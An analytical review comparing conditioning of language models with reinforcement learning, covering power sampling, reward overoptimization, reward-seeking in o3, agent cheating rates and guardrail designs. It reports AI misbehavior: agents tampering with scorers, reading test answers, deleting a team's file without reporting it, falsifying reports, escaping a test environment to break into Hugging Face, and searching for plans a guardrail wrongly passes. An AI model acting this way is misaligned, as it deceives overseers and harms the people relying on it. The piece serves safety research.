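Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that the existing methods don't sample from the power distribution. When they ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps with a high α, it mostly accepted any rewrite with a higher probability and then got stuck.

Much simpler methods reproduced most of the gains. One is best-of-*N*, which here means drawing several low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A variant generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter base model scored 63.1% at low temperature, 67.2% with best-of-*N*, 70.0% with the variant and 70.6% with a later, faster form of power sampling. On GPQA, best-of-*N* slightly beat that form of power sampling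 for all three models tested.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. This gave the best results of any method for one model that already followed instructions well. For the base model, it produced uselessly short answers, because a short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one. The cruder samplers did not have this problem because they did not reach the power distribution.

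The second test, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used harder problems. This group, which is not the one behind the two chess studies, worked mainly with a 4-billion-parameter base model and 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over choosing the likeliest token every time. It scored 9.6% compared with 16.7% on the 2024 problems, and 13.8% compared with 13.3% on the 2025 problems. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse with power sampling in both years.

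Length was part of the trouble. With Zhang and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%. Karan and Du had allowed only 3,072 tokens and tested mostly easier problems. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues also found that power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2 to 4 points, but reinforcement learning beat power sampling by 8 to 12 points.

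These tests cover models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and answers of at most 8,192 tokens. Tang and colleagues let their trillion-parameter model write up to 64,000 tokens in training. A larger base model might give higher probabilities to good reasoning, which would help power sampling, but longer answers would make the sampling harder. The tests therefore don't show how much of a frontier model's ability sampling from its base model could recover.

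### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the token choices responsible for the gain. They ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same unfinished answer. When both gave the highest probability to the same next token, the base model sampled as usual. When their top tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. The hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

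The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin that way raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. But copying the trained model's other visible habits lowered accuracy. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have become better at noticing when its reasoning had gone wrong.

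The trained model did no better than its base model when both had 256 attempts, solving 61.4% of the problems compared with the base model's 61.6%. The hybrid solved 67.5%, because it kept more of the base model's variety. Its lead was statistically clear over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never find.

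Changing 4% of the tokens moves the hybrid far from the base model. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 borrowed ones. At each of those positions, the base model gave a different token a higher probability, so the borrowed token's probability was at most one half. Always inserting the borrowed token therefore adds at least one bit of KL divergence per position, or at least about 250 bits per answer. Filtering for correct answers when the base model is right 10% of the time adds only 3.3 bits.

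### What trial and error costs

Rejection sampling needs 1/*p* attempts on average for a success of probability *p*, and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance of at least one. The checker also has to become more reliable as successes become rarer. The last column below assumes a checker that accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Share of accepted answers that are right |
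|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | about 3 million | 0.1% |

The base model that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote about 3,250 tokens per answer. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, each success would take over three billion tokens on average. If training raised the chance to one in ten, a success would take about 65,000 tokens, 50,000 times fewer, even though the trained model's answers are longer. If each attempt took an hour, a million attempts would take 114 years of machine time.

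The checker is an even bigger problem. A million attempts would produce one right answer and about 1,000 wrong ones that the checker also accepts. For 99% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in every 100 million wrong answers. A program that verifies formal proofs might be that reliable, but a human reviewer wouldn't be.

Reinforcement learning can't easily start from a success rate of one in a million either. If it samples attempts at a problem in groups of 16, as Tang and colleagues did, only about one group in 62,500 will contain a success, and the model learns nothing about that problem from the others. In a small experiment on physics problems, Yang found that training raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. Training has to improve the model on easier problems first and rely on that improvement carrying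 over to harder ones. A user who samples from a fixed base model gets no such help, because the chance of success is the same on every attempt.

Without a checker, someone sampling from the base model also has to work out which answer is right. In 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems, the base model produced at least one right answer for 30% of them. Someone with no answer key could take the most common of the 16 answers, but it was right for only 16.7% of the problems. The trained model was right for 19.3% on a single attempt and for 25.8% with the most common of its 16 answers. Taking the most common answer also discards rare correct ones, and it doesn't work for an essay or a research proposal, where good answers rarely match word for word.

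Power sampling still works in such cases because it needs only the model's own probabilities. Karan and Du found that it beat both ordinary sampling and reinforcement learning for all three of their models on a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model. But power sampling favors answers that were already likely, so it can't pick out a good idea that the model rarely produces.

Reinforcement learning needs a checker only during training. The trained model can then attempt problems that nobody can check, and some of its improvement carries over. Almost all the training in Yang's sample was on mathematics, yet it made the model more reliable on physics in all 16 cases where the starting model usually had room to finish. The average gain was about 3 percentage points. This is an advantage over sampling, though physics is much closer to mathematics than most tasks that lack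 a checker.

### If training only makes conditioning cheaper

If reinforcement learning only reduces the computing power that conditioning needs, a conditioned base model could solve whatever the trained model solves, given a good checker and enough computing power. The gap in capability would be a difference in computing power, which developers could reduce by training the model to imitate its own filtered answers, doing the search once instead of for every question. This would help the case for conditioning, because a design that costs more to run can still compete where people value its safety.

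But the safety gap would shrink as well. If both methods draw on the same successful answers, they also draw on the same ways of cheating the checker. When the base model fools the checker more often than it solves the problem, most of the answers that pass will be cheats, whether they come from filtering or training. A developer who chose filtering to avoid this would get the same cheating less efficiently.

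If reinforcement learning instead finds strategies that the base model would practically never produce, as the 33 extra problems in *AuXSpec* may suggest, then staying close to the base model protects against strange behavior but also rules out some of what makes the trained system useful. It is therefore hard to argue both that conditioning can match reinforcement learning and that conditioning is much safer because it can't reach the same strategies.

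Conditioning could still keep some advantage if training changes a model more than success requires, as the hybrid's 250 bits suggest. Most of those bits probably reflect harmless rewording, but a reward for correct answers doesn't guarantee that. If the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, filtering for correct answers can make other behavior at most ten times as likely (the 1/*p* limit). This advantage is greatest on problems that the base model often solves, where filtering also needs few samples. If the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, filtering needs about a million samples per correct answer, and the limit offers little protection.

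## How misbehavior grows as the pressure on a score rises

The safety case for conditioning assumes that a conditioned model misbehaves less than an equally capable model trained by reinforcement learning. A direct test would use both methods to raise the same flawed score, then compare how much real quality improves and how much the resulting models cheat. OpenAI researchers ran something close to the quality comparison in 2022, and more recent work measures cheating in models already trained by reinforcement learning.

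### Two ways to push one flawed score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models that follow written instructions. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as true quality. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy.

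The first way of raising the proxy score was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is close to conditioning on a high rank. An answer can be kept only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability can rise by at most a factor of *n*, a limit similar to the 1/*p* limit. The second way was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

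With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and count quality from the starting model's average. The results fit two formulas:

Best-of-*n*: quality = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: quality = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

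Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that best-of-*n* loses everything it gained at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. But the divergence of best-of-*n* grows only with the logarithm of *n*. If quality peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, and few users would draw that many. In reinforcement learning, each step changes a model that earlier steps have already changed, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run would therefore lose its whole gain after only about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. The number of samples required gives best-of-*n* some accidental protection that reinforcement learning lacks.

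### Equal distance or equal score

At the same KL divergence, best-of-*n* showed more of both the early gain and the later loss than reinforcement learning, so selection seems riskier on this measure. However, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a model, such as harmless rewording, add to the divergence without affecting the proxy score or true quality.

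It is fairer to compare the two methods at equal proxy scores, because both push up the proxy score. The two curves then look much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-*n* to reach the same true quality, so best-of-*n* was the cleaner method for modest gains. Reinforcement learning then peaked at a higher true quality than best-of-*n* ever reached. This is roughly the trade-off that the dilemma predicts, although the differences were small and came from one experimental setting.

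Independent, light-tailed error in the proxy score wouldn't explain the fall in quality. If quality and error follow bell curves and vary equally, every two extra points of proxy score bring one extra point of quality, however high the score. Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

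This explanation fits the finding that larger proxy models gave a smaller loss. More labels helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Enlarging the model that writes the answers had less effect. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best quality at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and true quality. This is mildly good news for conditioning because it suggests that a better predictor doesn't automatically exploit a score more. However, these models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

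Developers can also replace the proxy as they go, collecting new labels and training a new reward model in each of *k* rounds. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is then *k* times as far from the starting model and *k* times as high. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, which can't remain true as *k* keeps growing.

The same rise and fall appears in methods that have no separate reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula and the best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fit about equally well. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Developers still lack a simple rule for how much feedback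 a given amount of pressure requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

### Labeling text as good or bad

Best-of-*n* conditions a model by selecting from its outputs. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put the condition into training instead. Their method is a Decision Transformer with only two possible scores, "good" and "bad". They trained small language models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text or code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers inserted the matching marker before it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and after training the user asked for the good kind by putting the "good" marker in the prompt.

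The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard Python style guide. On the first task, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a text was offensive fell from 1.41% with ordinary training to 0.11%.

Labeling from the start also worked better than adding the labels late. Korbak and colleagues trained some models without labels on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then with labels on the rest. The detector found 1.3 pieces of personal information per 1,000 characters when the model had labels throughout, 1.8 when it had them for the second half, and 2.3 when it had them for the last tenth. The difference was larger when another language model searched for prompts to draw out personal information. The model with labels throughout needed ten rounds of this search to do as badly as a late-labeled model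 did after one. But its results were still getting worse at the tenth round, so the labels made bad behavior harder to elicit but did not remove it.

The labeled models roughly matched ordinary ones on language-understanding tests and were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, but they were worse at writing working programs and their text was less varied. Discarding the bad documents also worked well and gave the best code style, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from a much stronger model's predictions than any other method did. As with the Atari agents, the models learned usefully from bad examples as long as those examples were labeled.

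Two of the other methods compared were reinforcement learning algorithms that weight each piece of text by its reward. They reduced the unwanted text only slightly and lost more capability, which favors conditioning. But both trained models only on a fixed set of documents, never on the models' own outputs. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with the more usual kind of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, but left it out because they couldn't get it to compete with supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore hard to say how a well-tuned version would have done.

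A more basic problem with using these results in the safety debate is that the same scorers labeled the training text and graded the finished models. A model that had learned to write offensive text in a form the classifier missed would have scored very well. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce text that earns a requested label with little sacrifice, but it can't show whether the model exploits flaws in the label. Asking for inoffensive text was probably also a mild demand, since most text is already inoffensive.

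The team's post about the paper, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argues that conditional training should exploit a scorer less than reinforcement learning does. A model conditioned on "good" gains nothing by scoring further above the threshold, which makes it similar to a quantilizer. It also learns only from existing text, so it cannot influence its own training data. The post presents these points as hypotheses. It also says that conditional training would probably need more data than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce a usable assistant, and suggests using it to reduce the amount of RLHF rather than replace it.

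In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mentioned a way to test the idea. One could condition a Decision Transformer on each possible proxy score, measure the true quality of its output, and compare the results with the curves for the other two methods. A test of cheating would similarly need to compare models at the same level of performance. Suppose a filtered model solves 30% of its tasks honestly and cheats on 5%, while a model trained by reinforcement learning solves 60% honestly and cheats on 10%. The filtered model cheats half as often, but it also solves half as many tasks honestly, and it might cheat just as often if pushed to the same level.

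### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also start to seek the grader's approval itself, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

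Such cases are suggestive, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and it may distrust what a prompt tells it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs by training. They wrote fake articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, because a model might otherwise adopt a style just from reading about it so often. If the first copy uses the style that graders reward in the first set 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" is 50 points in the grader's favor.

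They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that trained for capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed much less. So the model was becoming more responsive specifically to graders rather than to authority in general.

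The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could finish only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Whether the model had learned that graders reward honesty or success at any cost had little effect on the early version's behavior but a large effect on the late version's. A model like the late version could pass an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, then behave differently where it expects another kind of reward.

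The measure also gave the expected results on models whose habits were known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. This version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less deeply.

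This is the best evidence so far that pressure on a score changes what a model responds to as well as how often it succeeds. But it comes from one training run of one developer's model, and it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had filtered the same model's answers and trained it to imitate the good ones. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project, though, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in length or variety.

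### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post analyzing a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start, and the variety required follows a scaling law.

As a simpler, invented example, suppose a model can pass a training task either through a habit that works only on that task or by working out what the grader wants, a general strategy that works on every task but starts out a million times rarer. Suppose also that a strategy's weight doubles with each round of training in which it succeeds. After 40 rounds on one task, both weights have doubled 40 times, so the general strategy is still a million times rarer. If the 40 rounds are split evenly between two tasks, each habit doubles only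 20 times, while the general strategy doubles 40 times. The 20 extra doublings multiply its relative weight by about a million, so it becomes about as common as each habit. With four tasks, it becomes about a thousand times as common as each habit.

*Physics of RL* offers the link to variety only as a hypothesis about real training. The invented example leaves out the possibility that real models learn useful general skills that compete with reward-seeking. Better measurements could help settle such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

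If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for some forms of conditioning too. A developer who repeatedly filters for passing answers on many different tasks, and retrains the model on them each time, also favors strategies that pass on every task. A single mild filter is safer, because the 1/*p* limit keeps a very rare strategy rare.

### Cheating rates of commercial agents

A model can have a tendency to seek reward without ever cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, counts actual cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free some shared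 storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

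The highest rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models differ almost eightfold. Some very capable commercial agents rarely cheat in tests like these. That counts against a strong version of the dilemma, in which any system pushed hard enough to be useful must cheat often. The rates can't be used to rank training methods, because the developers don't publish enough about their training to compare it, and the models also differ in size, data, safety training and date.

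The o3 results make the low rates less reassuring, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave when it suspects a test for cheating. One bad case can also matter more than an average. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The report also mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere.

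Measured rates also depend on who measures them and how. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search records of agents' actions for cheating, and treats its results as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says its figures reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Comparisons within one test are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between tests.

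### Prompts that lower and raise cheating

Prompting is a form of conditioning, and two experiments from 2026 changed only the prompt or other material a model saw. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 attempts audited. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passing attempts involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Models solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

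Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. So asking for honest work greatly reduces cheating with almost no effort, even in models that have probably had extensive reinforcement learning. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when told not to. The kind of cheating also changed, with less searching of the web and more probing of the systems that ran the test.

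Material in the context can push just as strongly toward cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier work.

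Nobody retrained these models between conditions, so the added cheating came entirely from what they had read. A conditioned predictor could easily have the same weakness, since it continues whatever pattern its context suggests, as Mixtral did when silence led to more silence. Filtering out a cheat may come too late if other agents have already seen it. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

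## Whether a capability gap would doom conditioning-based designs

Suppose conditioned models are safer than systems trained heavily with reinforcement learning, but stay weaker. A common argument is that they would then make little difference, because developers compete and at least one will build and use the stronger kind of system. If that system is dangerous, it endangers everyone, including the people who chose the safer design, and a weaker system can do nothing to stop it.

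Every step of this argument is open to doubt. A weak but safe system might be able to do the one task that removes the danger, or to monitor the stronger systems. Rules might keep developers from using the stronger systems. Those systems also might not be very dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable commercial models, cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. If strong systems turn out to be safe, they will outcompete conditioned designs, but nobody will have needed those designs for safety.

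### How large the gap is

The best public figures come from a debate about how to slow AI development. They compare a finished model's ability with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicted text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, uses them to show how much ability the loss misses. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these values for four OpenAI models:

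| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

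These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between conditioning and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o was trained with some reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it isn't a pure predictor. On the other hand, the scores don't include any improvement a user could get by filtering hundreds of GPT-4o's answers.

The gap also seems to have lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, although the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Better pretraining helps a conditioned design, but it doesn't close the gap by itself, because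 competitors can apply reinforcement learning to the same improved model.

The argument from competition may depend more on how many months a design is behind than on how many points lower it scores. In *TasteVal*, models' efficiency at research doubled about every three months. If that rate held, a design half as efficient as the best system would be about three months behind it, and a design a year behind would be about one sixteenth as efficient.

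### Enough ability for a single job

Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman" abilities from language models. They want a careful developer to use those abilities quickly on something that greatly reduces the danger from everyone's AI, and their main candidate is alignment research. They don't expect the developer to stay ahead at everything.

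The paper also suggests that a predictor could spend a few days comparing many arguments for slowing down to find the ones most likely to persuade other laboratories. It could forecast technology in unrelated fields, and the profits could pay for safety work. In the paper's plan, developers would use each model for whatever it can safely do, rather than rely on one dramatic act. They would start with simple tasks such as predicting a single researcher's best days. Users can ask early models about longer periods with less risk of predicting a malign superintelligence, because these models arrive longer before anyone could build one.

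The developer has to hurry because powerful predictors are dangerous when used carelessly. Hubinger and colleagues expect other developers to copy the leader's training method once it has been shown to work, and so to have similar predictors soon after. But trying a new prompt costs far less than trying a new training run, so they don't have the same reason to copy the leader's careful prompts. Even inside the leading laboratory, someone curious about their great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, might ask the predictor and receive a manipulative answer from a predicted AI. Others could ask for weapon designs. Researchers could also use the predictor to develop more capable AI, which would leave less time for safety work.

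This hurry makes the predictor itself less safe. In the analysis by Lucassen and colleagues, a developer who asks for too little may run out of time before someone else's AI causes a disaster, while one who asks for too much may get the work of a hidden malign AI. The table below combines the two risks, using the earlier invented probability of 0.001 for a hidden AI and invented figures for the rivals:

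| Chance that people would meet the request | Hidden AI is the author | Rival causes a disaster first | Either one | Either one, if rules cut the rival risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 30% | 31% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 2% | 51% | 50% |

If dangerous rivals are close behind, the developer does best to make the middle request and accept a 9% chance of reading a malign AI's work. If rules hold the rivals back, the mildest request becomes the safest. A capability gap therefore makes a conditioned design less useful and also pushes its users toward the rare requests that make it dangerous.

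The plan also assumes that the first models able to transform the world will fall below the max-human ceiling. Events in 2026 support this fairly well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. An ideal research team could do all of this in five years, and probably much of the year's new mathematics too. So there seems to be a lot of valuable work below the ceiling.

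But the plan also needs people to use conditioning to get this work out of the models, and that part has gone badly. Developers did copy one another's training methods, as the paper expected, but those methods now include reinforcement learning. The scores in the table of OpenAI models also support the critics' claim that a careful developer would have to wait for a larger model to do what a smaller one already does, since even GPT-4.5, with its better base model, didn't match o1.

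A conditioned design meant for one job, such as safety research, can be far behind at everything else, but it must become good enough at that job before a rival's system becomes dangerous. Suppose the strongest systems become good enough for useful safety research a year before they become dangerous. A conditioned design that is nine months behind them has three months to do the research, and one that is a year behind has none. The strategy also fails if nobody can tell good safety research from persuasive mistakes, or if the research requires the same abilities that make a system dangerous. If the reinforcement-learning systems can safely do the research during that year, the conditioned design adds little.

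### A predictor beside a stronger agent

A predictor might be useful without doing the work itself, by blocking an agent's dangerous actions. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system has no goals in the world. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

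Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is different from extracting research from a predictor, as Hubinger and colleagues want to do. Their predictor continues a text as its likely author would, so the user has to worry about who that author is. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate whether a statement is true. The guardrail's questions also come from actions that an agent has proposed, so nobody has to condition on a very unlikely success.

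It is hard to decide what to do when the theories disagree. Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.8%, and most of it comes from the least likely theory. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would allow the action, even though the chance of harm is 50% under one theory.

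To get safer estimates, an earlier paper with several of the same authors, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proves limits on the true probability of harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In the example, a guardrail that used the worst estimate from any theory with at least a 5% probability would put the risk at 2% and block the action. If it also included the 1% theory, it would put the risk at 50%. The method resembles Cohen's cautious imitator and has a similar drawback, which is that the guardrail blocks more harmless actions as it includes more unlikely theories. The paper leaves open how to compute such limits for a large, realistic set of theories.

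An agent with a guardrail is nearly as capable as one without, apart from the blocked actions and the time spent checking. The guardrail can therefore be much worse than the agent at making plans, but the gap in their ability to predict what plans will do must be much smaller. Bengio told the *Guardian* in June 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. That is a demanding standard for a design whose main problem is that it may be weaker. Bengio had just founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system with about $30 million, and hoped a demonstration would persuade governments or AI companies to fund one at the scale of the frontier models.

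The standard may be stricter than some tasks require. A simple program can check a proof that no person could have found, and a reviewer can reject an agent's request for a password without understanding the rest of its plan. But harm can depend on a long chain of consequences that only the agent foresees.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a weaker check that allows for some capability gap. Before deploying a powerful AI, a developer could ask a predictor what cameras around the world will show afterward. If the prediction shows a ruined world, the developer has good reason not to deploy. But a prediction of a healthy world proves little, because the new AI might be able to fake what every camera shows.

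Critics doubt that this kind of design will stay competitive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat systems that only answer questions. Agents are worth more because they can act without waiting for a person. They should also become better at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. If so, a predictor that learns only from the data people give it will fall behind even at prediction. Bengio and colleagues could reply that people, or a separate program they control, can choose the experiments, but this would probably be slower.

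The guardrail can also fail because the agent searches for harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly passes. Suppose it passes one harmful plan in 10,000. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Training an agent by reinforcement learning with the guardrail running could exploit these errors less visibly, because plans that pass earn more reward than plans that don't. The guardrail's estimate then becomes another proxy score. Developers could limit the number of attempts and keep the guardrail out of training, but a company in a race could more easily turn the guardrail off whenever it gets in the way.

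### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

Both of these uses depend on developers choosing to hold back or check their agents. In the autumn of 2026, several leading developers proposed making this mandatory for all of them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

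On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out a plan in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes its two principles. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and could loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped a training environment, and it says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

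Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both rank models in the same order. The idea came from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argues that most AI methods only harness the intelligence of a model trained to predict a huge body of text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring what AI does. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

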